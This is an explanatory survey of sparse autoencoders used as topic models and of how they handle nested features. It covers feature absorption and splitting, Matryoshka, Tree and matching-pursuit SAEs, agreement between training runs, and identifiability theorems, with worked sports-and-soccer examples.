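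## Sparse autoencoders on text embeddings as topic models

An embedding model turns a document into one vector, its embedding, and gives similar vectors to documents on similar subjects. An SAE trained on these vectors represents each document as a sum of a few dictionary directions, much as LDA represents it as a mixture of topics. Girrbach and Akata argue that one can derive the SAE's training objective from a topic model.

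### A version of LDA for vectors

Their continuous topic model follows LDA step by step, but adds up vectors instead of counting words.

| Step | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Topic proportions θ | drawn from a Dirichlet distribution | the same |
| Number of draws | the document's length, from a Poisson distribution | the number of contributions, from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ |
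| Each draw | a topic, then a word from it | a topic, then a direction close to the topic's own and a strength from a gamma distribution |
| Result | word counts | the sum of all directions times their strengths, plus noise |

The contributions play the part of words but need not correspond to actual words in the document. To get from this model to an SAE, Girrbach and Akata make three assumptions:

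1. Each document has a huge number of tiny contributions. As ρ grows, the shape parameter α₀ of the strengths shrinks, so that ρα₀ approaches a constant κ.
2. Every contribution from a topic points exactly in the topic's direction.
3. Once the proportions θ are known, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

Let aₖ be the total strength of topic k. It then follows a gamma distribution with shape κθₖ and rate β, and the sum s of all the strengths follows one with shape κ. If κ is large, each topic's share of s is close to θₖ, so one can replace a by sθ. With the dictionary D from the earlier notation and noise of variance σ², the negative log-probability of θ and s given the embedding x is, up to a constant,

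$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-Da\|_2^2+\beta s+(1-\kappa)\log s+\sum_k(1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k,\qquad a=s\theta,$$

where the αₖ are the Dirichlet parameters. Setting κ and every αₖ to 1 removes both logarithms. Since the activations are nonnegative and add up to s, what remains is the squared error plus β‖a‖₁, which is the standard SAE objective with λ = 2σ²β. Minimising it gives the maximum a posteriori estimate, the most probable proportions and total strength for that document.

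One difficulty is that κ has to be large in one step and equal to 1 in the next. Suppose a document is half soccer and half politics. With κ = 100, each topic supplies between 40 and 60 per cent of the total strength about 95 per cent of the time. With κ = 1, one of the two supplies more than 90 per cent about 41 per cent of the time, so the activations estimate θ poorly. Keeping κ large doesn't help, because the term in log s then favours a particular total strength instead of the smallest.

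Giving each activation its own exponential prior leads to the same penalty more simply, so the topic model is not the only way to derive the SAE objective.

This version of the model also does not generate documents with only a few topics. With 3,072 topics and every αₖ equal to 1, the largest topic in a typical document would have a share of about 0.3 per cent. The codes are still sparse because the most probable estimate is sparse.

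### An estimate that need not be unique

The derivation shows what the objective estimates, but it doesn't show that the estimate is unique. It also assumes that D is known, while training has to learn it. Even when D is known, two estimates can tie, as in the earlier example of the square, where the centre was the average of either pair of opposite corners.

Showing that a dictionary is unique requires other assumptions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every embedding is an exact sum of at most k dictionary directions, and that no small set of directions is close to linearly dependent. They also assume that every combination of k latents occurs, with enough variety in their strengths. They then prove that no other dictionary of the same size can reproduce the embeddings with k active latents each, and that a smaller dictionary would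 need at least 2k.

Nested topics violate the condition on combinations, because soccer never occurs without sports. The sports and soccer directions s and c from the first example of feature absorption are now part of a larger dictionary. If sports is always at least as strong as soccer when both are active, a dictionary with the blend (s + c)/√2 in place of c still reproduces every document exactly, with no more active latents than before.

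| Document | Penalty with s and c | Penalty with s and the blend |
|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 1 |
| s + c | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3s + c | 4 | 3.41 |

The objective therefore favours learning the blend over the true soccer direction. The penalty counts sports and soccer separately, even though the presence of soccer gives information about sports.

Girrbach and Akata say the independence assumption limits their derivation. They suggest that SAEs designed for nested features, such as Matryoshka SAEs, could lead to a hierarchical topic model. The assumption applies only once θ is known, so another option would be to keep it and let the proportions be correlated, as in pachinko allocation. The objective would then need a more complicated penalty.

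Peng and colleagues prove an adjusted theorem for data in which a parent feature is active whenever its child is. Under this theorem, a large enough SAE with suitable sparsity should recover both features. A broad latent that splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows should therefore reappear in a still larger dictionary.

The test used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models and three known hierarchies: prefixes, geography and species. At every level, recovery was best with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents, the two largest sizes. In some cases, the parents did become harder to find and then easier again as the SAEs grew. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking tree because the hierarchies were fixed in advance. It shows that latents exist for both parents and children, but not that someone without the hierarchy could work out which belongs under which.

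### Merging latents into topics

SAE-TM, Girrbach and Akata's practical method, leaves a trained SAE unchanged and adds two steps. The first learns a word distribution Bₖ for every latent k by making the words of the documents as probable as possible under

$$P(w\mid\text{document})=0.3\,P_0(w)+0.7\sum_k\theta_k\,B_k(w),$$

where θₖ is the latent's share of the document's total activation and P₀ is a background distribution of generally frequent words. The background does the job that the root does in hLDA, so the latents don't all have to account for common words. Its constant share causes no ambiguity here, because P₀ is fixed beforehand rather than learned.

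A weight of 0.3 is a fairly safe choice. Coherence was stable for weights between 0.2 and 0.5, while larger weights made the topics steadily more diverse.

The second step represents each latent by the average word vector of its most probable words and groups the latents by k-means clustering. A merged topic is the weighted average of its latents' word distributions, so it is a summary parent. The user can choose any number of topics without retraining the SAE. But k-means will divide any set of latents into 50 groups or 500, and the latents in one of the 500 groups may be split among several of the 50. The method also groups latents by the similarity of their words' meanings and doesn't use their co-occurrence in documents, which is the main evidence for a hierarchy.

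Girrbach and Akata tested SAE-TM on newsgroup postings, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets, in collections of 18,846 to about 1.2 million documents. They trained an SAE with 3,072 latents on each collection and compared the results with those of eight neural topic models. They used a language model, Phi-4, to judge the intruder test, where guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time, and to rate each topic's coherence from 0 to 100. They measured diversity as the average distance between the top words of different topics.

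| Average over five collections | SAE-TM, 50 topics | Best other model | SAE-TM, 500 topics | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders found (per cent) | 54.3 | 44.6 | 40.5 | 31.8 |
| Coherence rating | 77.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 59.6 |
| Diversity | 3.67 | 3.87 | 3.57 | 3.70 |

SAE-TM ranked second in average diversity, but with 50 topics it ranked third to fifth on every collection. Two models that were usually more diverse each produced nearly identical topics for the tweets, which sharply lowered their averages. When diversity was measured by the share of unique words, SAE-TM's average ranked fourth or fifth.

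Such failures also affect the average scores on the intruder test. With 500 topics, CombinedTM beat SAE-TM on newsgroup postings, by 43.5 to 36.8 per cent, and on restaurant reviews, but scored no better than chance on film reviews and tweets. Much of SAE-TM's advantage in the averages comes from never failing in this way.

Coherent topics can still be irrelevant to a particular document. Phi-4, used as a judge, rated topics that SAE-TM marked as active as relevant to the document only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the best competitor. Girrbach and Akata suggest that active topics are often too broad for the judge to recognise. None of these tests involved links between topics.

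### Using latents as words

A different approach keeps an ordinary topic model but replaces its vocabulary with SAE latents. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) used an existing SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the activations of the language model Gemma 2. For each document, they counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that strongly activated each latent, then fitted LDA and two other topic models to these counts.

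A language model compared the topics from latent-based and word-based models on eight text collections, using two kinds of topic description, for 16 comparisons in total. A latent-based model ranked first in 14 of them. On the two collections where 68 people made the same kind of comparison, their rankings largely agreed with the language model's. The gains were largest for short or abstract texts, such as Reddit comments and poems, where most of the latent-based topics had no close equivalent in word-based LDA.

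All of these topics are flat. Adding a hierarchy would be harder with latents than with words, because several latents can be active on the same token. If "goalkeeper" activates both a sports latent and a soccer latent, LDA treats them as two separate draws. The anchor-word argument assumes that such draws are independent given their topics, so its guarantee doesn't automatically apply to counts of latents.

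In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained SAEs on document embeddings and also fitted LDA to the activations. They measured how well the topics matched human categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On newsgroup postings, their topics scored 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the best neural model and 0.37 for LDA on words. On Reuters articles, LDA on words scored slightly higher than their topics.

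Joh and Yu also found that topic models benefit from latents that people cannot easily interpret. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, raising the number active per document from 8 to 32 improved the newsgroup score from 0.56 to 0.66, but the share of latents whose labels reliably predicted their activity fell from 35 to 14 per cent. Dropping the latents without reliable labels generally made the topics worse. Joh and Yu therefore use one SAE to estimate the topic proportions and another to describe the topics.

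Joh and Yu's closest result to a hierarchy was that larger SAEs predicted the activations of smaller ones better than vice versa. This would happen if the larger SAEs had more specific latents, but it could also happen because they usually had more latents to predict from. They caution that the result isn't direct evidence that individual latents split cleanly.

### Themes or directions for steering

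Girrbach and Akata conclude from their derivation that latents are themes, not directions for steering a model. Steering means adding a direction to a model's vectors to change what it does. The conclusion does not follow, because in their model every theme is a direction, and adding that direction gives a document more of the theme. Their model does not describe how a language model would respond to the altered vector, so only experiments can show whether latents can be used for steering.

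Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be less effective than other methods for acting on known concepts, and recommends them for discovering unknown ones. But *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that single latents steer far better when researchers choose them by their effect on the model's output. Latents that only responded to relevant input were relatively ineffective. So a latent can detect a theme well without being good at producing it, although some latents do work for steering.

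O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered a search engine for scientific papers by switching off one latent in a query's embedding and strengthening another. A language model then had to identify the changed latents from the search results. When the changed embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model was about 20 per cent more accurate than when the researchers had reworded the query instead.

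Zheng and colleagues steered text generation with a weighted sum of all the latents in a topic. A judge, given equal numbers of steered and ordinary texts, picked a steered one as most typical of the topic in 84 to 99 per cent of trials. Using all of a topic's latents worked better than using the top one, five or ten, which suggests that a single latent often captures only part of a theme. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise proposes adding related latents that have split off from the same feature. A drawback of strong steering was higher perplexity, which rose from about 6 to between 11 and 20 at the highest setting that Zheng and colleagues tried.

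### Feature families in scientific abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for a hierarchy among the latents themselves. They had trained SAEs of many sizes on the embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, and they focus on those with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. A "feature family" in their sense is a frequently active parent latent with several rarer children. They found families as follows:

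1. Keep only the latents whose labels reliably predict their activity.
2. Count how often each pair is active in the same abstract, divide by how often one of the two is active, and drop pairs that score below 0.1.
3. Connect the latents by a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that don't form a loop.
4. Point each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one.
5. Remove the parents and repeat, to find smaller and overlapping families.

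The third step never allows loops, so the tree shape of a family isn't a finding about the data. The threshold is also low for a hierarchy, since a true parent should be active in every document where its child is active.

As a check, O'Neill and colleagues measured how much more often parents were active with their children than children were with each other. The median ratio was between 7 and 12 for astronomy and between 1.2 and 3.5 for machine learning. But a parent is by construction more frequent than its children. With a parent active in 20 per cent of abstracts and each child in 2 per cent, the ratio would be 10 even if all were independent. A fairer comparison would use unrelated latents with the same frequencies.

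In another check, GPT-4o wrote one description for each family and then used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. Median F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.73 and 0.86. These scores suggest that the families have common themes, but the check doesn't test which latent is the parent. Depending on the SAE, only 23 to 41 per cent of latents belonged to a family with a reliable description.

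Links between SAEs of different sizes can mislead too. O'Neill and colleagues matched each latent in a larger SAE to the latent with the most similar direction in a smaller one. Some matches looked like real refinements, such as a latent for periodic signals in blazars (a kind of active galaxy) matched to one for periodicity in general. But latents for Lyman break galaxies and Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe were also matched to the one for luminous blue variables, a type of star, probably because the three abbreviations are LBG, LTB and LBV.

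*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes more direct tests, including how often the parent is active when its child is. This share would be only 20 per cent for the independent latents above, and close to 100 per cent for a real parent. Absorption can lower it even when the hierarchy is real, and it systematically damaged the hierarchies in the paper's experiments on images. For astronomy, O'Neill and colleagues suggest comparing the families with the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus, a hierarchy drawn up by people, but they leave this for future work.

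## Nested features in language-model activations: which lessons hold

hLDA moves the words that several topics share up into their parent. An SAE trained on nested features tends to move the parent's content down into the children. The parent's latent then stays silent on many inputs where it should fire, which is feature absorption.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

Let s and c be the earlier sports and soccer directions, and consider the dictionary that replaces c with the blend (s + c)/√2. Suppose every sports input contains s with strength 1, and a fraction q of these inputs also contain c with strength 1.

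| Input | Share of sports inputs | Penalty with s and c | Penalty with s and the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| general sports: s | 1 − q | 1 | 1 |
| soccer: s + c | q | 2 | 1.41 |
| average | | 1 + q | 1 + 0.41q |

Reconstruction is equally good either way, so the blend scores better on the objective for any q above zero. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but the blend still frees one of its k places on every soccer input.

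A standard encoder can compute the absorbed code. The sports latent equals the input's s component minus its c component, which is 1 on general sports and 0 on soccer. The soccer latent equals the c component times √2. The direction s remains in the dictionary, but anyone who uses its latent to find sports text will miss all soccer text.

In hLDA, a document's level proportions always sum to one, so using the sports topic cannot increase a penalty on their total, but storing "team" again in each child topic lowers the prior probability. In an SAE, by contrast, every active latent adds to the penalty, but including s in all twenty child directions does not, because each direction has length one whatever it contains.

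If every sports input belongs to some particular sport, the sports latent never fires in the absorbed code, and training can reuse it for something else. This is feature splitting, where a general concept remains only as the component shared by several specialised directions.

### From the best dictionary to the trained one

Plascencia's *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites a proof by Lionel Levine that the best dictionary for one parent-child pair consists of the parent and the blend, as in the table. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies also create partial minima with absorption. At a partial minimum, training can't improve the result by changing only the encoder or only the dictionary. In the paper's example, one latent captures Border Collies and another captures the remaining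 dog breeds.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) introduced the term "absorption" and measured the failure using the first letters of words. A latent for words beginning with a certain letter did not activate on particular words that had latents of their own. Among public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the wider and sparser ones had higher absorption rates.

Training doesn't always get as far as absorption, though. Plascencia generated data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at a time. The features formed 128 pairs, and in a chosen fraction of the pairs one feature appeared only when the other did. None of the 3,500 trained SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although about a third had too few latents to do so. None contained a blend as the experiment defined it. In the 200 runs that followed the original protocol, reconstruction was almost perfect,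 but the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73.

The results were about as bad without any nesting, and doubling the training time in one setting barely changed them. So the penalty calculation explains which dictionary scores best under the objective, but a trained SAE may be far from that dictionary even if its reconstruction error is low.

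### Matryoshka SAEs

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective to protect general features. They ordered the latents and chose several cut-off points. The latents before each cut-off must reconstruct the input without the later ones, and training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors.

The sports example suggests why this works. Suppose the smallest group contains the sports latent but not the soccer latent. On a soccer input, that group's squared error is 1 if the sports latent fires and 2 if it stays silent, so staying silent now increases the error. Once the sports latent fires, only c is left for the soccer latent to reconstruct.

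Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a known tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, with about 1.2 features active at a time. A standard SAE with 20 latents showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only slight overlap. This problem was much easier than Plascencia's because it had as many dimensions as features.

They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B. These are the results with an average of 40 active latents.

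| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer. The absorption test covers only first letters, where the right answer is known, but the improvement is large, with a small loss in reconstruction.

Matryoshka training may introduce a bias. If the smallest group has a single latent for all sports inputs, its best direction leans from s towards c, because this reduces the error on soccer. With no bias term, the best direction is about 6 degrees from s when a tenth of the inputs are about soccer, and 32 degrees when half are. The parent latent then partly represents its most common child. The errors of the larger groups counteract this, but it isn't obvious that they remove it.

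### Matching-pursuit SAEs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) keeps the ordinary objective but changes the encoder. Its matching-pursuit SAE picks the direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Each remainder is orthogonal to the direction just removed. This suits hierarchies in which parent and child directions are orthogonal but sibling directions may overlap, a pattern that earlier work had found in language models.

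The paper tested this on an artificial tree with adjustable similarity between siblings. It reports that only the matching-pursuit SAE preserved the structure both within and between levels, and that Matryoshka SAEs did not.

The advantage did not carry over to first letters. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, trained several designs on GPT-2 small and found that matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but had more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. The sports example offers a possible reason. If the dictionary contains the blend, a greedy encoder selects it first on a soccer input because it matches the input perfectly, which leaves no residual for the sports latent to reconstruct.

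### Tree SAEs

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent below the top layer has an assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper layers must also reconstruct the input on their own. During training, the method periodically reassigns inactive children to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

The rule about firing would not be enough alone, because on a soccer input the sports latent could fire at a strength of 0.01 while the blend did almost all of the reconstruction. The upper layer's separate reconstruction penalizes such a weak activation.

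Their work also shows that identifying parents by co-activation can be misleading. One latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". Another, for "Republican" and "Democrat", fired only when the time latent did, but the time latent's activations on those words were weak and apparently meaningless. A third latent, which had no clear meaning and was active on about 20 per cent of tokens, qualified as a parent of most of the more specific latents.

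Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear classifier to detect the child's inputs, and require both the parent's and the child's directions to be close to the classifier's direction. Tree SAEs produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did. However, their architecture guarantees co-activation and their training objective encourages the alignment that the second condition measures, so the test favours them, though some of their pairs still failed it. Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting.

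### Archetypal SAEs

Archetypal SAEs, introduced in 2025, require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of actual activations, which keeps it within the convex hull of the data. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that this makes dictionaries more stable between runs.

For nested features, the restriction can force absorption. If the data contain only s and s + c, the hull is the line segment between them. This segment includes the direction of the blend, s + c, but not c, because no average of these inputs contains soccer without sports. Similarly, the smallest-shape rule for topics returned the same wrong blends of soccer and hockey every time.

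### When children collapse into their parent

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a different failure that they also call absorption. In their model, each child direction is the parent direction plus a residual of length α, and the residuals are orthogonal to the parent and to each other. Each input contains k children. The objective is the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active latent.

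| Code | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| one latent per active child | 0 | λk |
| the parent alone | α²k | λ |

The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With one active child there is no threshold, because the child's latent incurs no larger penalty than the parent's and leaves no error. A word usually refers to only one sport, so having one active child may be the most common case in text.

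Zhang and colleagues also show that a code with the parent and some of the residuals never beats both codes in the table. A code with the parent and all k residuals reproduces the input exactly, but it uses k + 1 latents instead of k. So among these codes, no value of λ favours keeping a parent together with what each child adds to it.

In simulations that compared the costs of the codes directly, the threshold was within 15 per cent of the observed transition in all 30 settings. Trained TopK SAEs matched the prediction to within one active latent in 12 of 16 settings.

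For a test on Pythia-160M, the researchers took word families from WordNet, such as fruit and its children apple, banana and pear. Their preregistered measure failed: the correlation was +0.41, and they had required −0.6 or lower. They traced this to an effect of family size. They then developed another measure, based on how well the dictionary's directions match the parent compared with the children, and settled on it before testing new families. Its correlations with the predicted threshold were −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. These are strong results for a single small model, but the theory assumes a penalty that TopK SAEs don't use, and steering with parent and child directions had equal effects.

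### Agreement between training runs

For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, *Position* reports an average similarity of 0.80 between dictionaries at the settings that gave the highest agreement. This is nearly the same agreement as Nelson and colleagues reported. It also reports that agreement depended strongly on how often a latent fired.

| Activations per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity |
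|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A child occurs less often than its parent, so the lower levels of a feature hierarchy are probably the least reproducible.

SAEs can disagree with each other even when they have found the true features. In one simulation with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs ended up with different ones.

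Agreement on the codes can be improved more than results from Nelson and colleagues' combined design suggested. Allowing negative activations without the design's other changes raised the overlap between active latents from 40 to 63 per cent on Pythia, but hardly changed it on an image model.

### Anchors and features that fire alone

No published theorem connects the topic-model results to nested SAE features. The comparisons below are inferences, mostly from the sports example, unless they cite an SAE paper.

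An anchor word has no direct counterpart in an activation vector, because the vector's coordinates lack the fixed meanings that words have. The closest substitute is an input on which only one feature fires, like a document about a single topic. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs can recover the true features, with a unique solution, when inputs are so sparse that nearly all contain at most one feature. A nested child never meets this condition, because its parent is present whenever the child is.

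Searching for corners, as the anchor-word algorithm does, also fails. Nonnegative combinations of 4,096 randomly spread dictionary directions in 768 dimensions can reach every point in the space, so the data need not have any corners. This is possible because the directions can have negative entries, whereas mixtures of topics always stay within a bounded region.

Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem with a weaker condition that suits SAEs better. A feature need not fire alone. It's enough that some pair of inputs has that feature in common and no other. Any two features must also appear on separate inputs whose active sets don't overlap. If, in addition, the directions active on any two inputs are far enough from being linearly dependent and the strengths vary enough, two SAEs with small errors must have nearly the same dictionary and codes. (The researchers corrected the condition on strengths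 while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.)

This is close to Ge and Zou's method of finding a topic where two faces of a shape meet. It can isolate sports, which soccer and hockey inputs share, but not soccer, because any two soccer inputs also share sports. The data can reveal the plane that contains s and c, but not where c lies in it.

The absorbed dictionary can satisfy the condition that the nested one violates, because its sports and soccer latents never fire together. The theorem could therefore guarantee that two runs agree on the wrong dictionary. The theorem is also far from applying to current SAEs. With 40 active latents, even in the best case, its bound requires an error below 1 per cent of an activation's length on every input. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia had a typical error of about 38 per cent.

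*Position* adapts an older theorem that requires exact reconstruction and a rich set of code combinations. Nested data violate its conditions much as they violate those of Peng and colleagues' first theorem. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown and identifies the smallest set that explains the data. Size alone can't determine the right set for nested features, because s with c and s with the blend are both sets of two directions.

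### Varying the parent's strength

In a topic tree, the parent's share had to vary between documents. The corresponding quantity for an SAE is the ratio of the parent's strength to the child's. Let r be the smallest value of this ratio that occurs. Of all the two-direction dictionaries that include s and reproduce every input exactly, the one whose other direction is that of rs + c has the lowest penalty.

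| Smallest ratio r | Angle between learned and true soccer directions | Penalty added per unit of soccer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.62 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.41 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.24 |

Variation in the ratio of parent to child activation reduces the error only if it includes inputs where the parent is weak relative to the child. If the ratio ranges from 1 to 10, the learned direction is no better than if the ratio were always 1, because sparsity selects the narrowest pair of directions that encloses the data. For topics with anchor words, any variation was enough in principle, because the anchors had already ruled out the blended solutions.

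Language models might represent some child features with only a weak component of the parent feature, which would make those children easier to separate. Researchers could measure the parent's relative strength in each child with linear classifiers, which don't depend on the SAE's latents.

### Branching and false parents

The theorem on tree-directed models identifies a parent because several branches share it. Comparing branches also makes sense for features, since a sports feature should fire on both soccer and hockey inputs, while each child feature fires on only some sports inputs.

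Absorption removes this co-occurrence evidence from the activations. If the soccer and hockey latents both absorb sports, the sports latent never fires with either of them, so the three look like siblings in the co-activation data. The dictionary still hints at the hierarchy, because the soccer and hockey directions now each include the sports direction s and have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other and 0.71 with s. Co-occurrence revealed the parent topic when word lists couldn't, but for absorbed features the directions may be more informative.

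The theorem also assumed that each document follows one path. A token in a language model typically activates dozens of latents from unrelated subjects, so it is on many paths at once. We can still compare the sets of inputs that activate different latents, but one latent can more easily cover another's inputs without being more general, as the time latent covered the political one. Looking for several different children doesn't remove this risk, because the latent that fired on 20 per cent of tokens appeared to have many.

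### Sparsity and dictionary size as prior settings

An SAE's dictionary size and sparsity affect the feature hierarchy much as η and γ affect a topic tree. Their effect is more direct because the researcher sets the number of latents instead of inferring it.

The penalty sets no natural limit on the number of latents. Suppose some inputs are 2s + c. Representing them with s and the blend gives a penalty of 2.41. Adding a latent that points exactly along 2s + c reduces it to 2.24, although no new concept has appeared, and every other ratio of s to c would justify another latent in the same way. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when the dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts.

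A smaller η tripled the number of leaves in the Medline trees, and the number of subfeatures likewise depends on the researcher's settings. A count of subfeatures therefore means little unless it stays stable across dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. With Matryoshka and Tree SAEs, the researcher also chooses the sizes of the groups or layers, and these sizes partly determine which features count as general.

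### Testing splits on flat data

Repeated splitting can produce a tree from a single topic, and an SAE can produce apparent children from independent features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are unrelated and each is present in 10 per cent of inputs. They occur together in 1 per cent of inputs, where a combined latent lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41. An SAE with enough latents may therefore learn "red triangle", which Bussmann and colleagues call feature composition. The direction of this latent has a similarity of 0.71 with "red", the same as the soccer blend's similarity with sports.

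The difference is that "triangle" also occurs without "red", whereas soccer never occurs without sports. Researchers could check this with a classifier for the supposed child's own content. If that content often appears without the parent, the latent represents a combination of features rather than a special case of the parent.

A more general test, like the one for topic alignment, would be to generate artificial activations from a fitted dictionary, with each latent firing independently at its measured rate, and then train new SAEs of several sizes on them. If the latents in these SAEs split about as often as the latents in SAEs trained on real activations, the splits would not be evidence of a hierarchy.

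Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They replaced the true children in their WordNet families with children from other families. In both layers, the real families gave a stronger correlation than any of the 500 random versions. They did not match the random families to the real ones in word frequency and several other respects at once, and they list this as the next control to add. Because their test keeps the trained SAE fixed, it can show that a dictionary reflects real families of words, but not how many splits the same training would produce from flat data.
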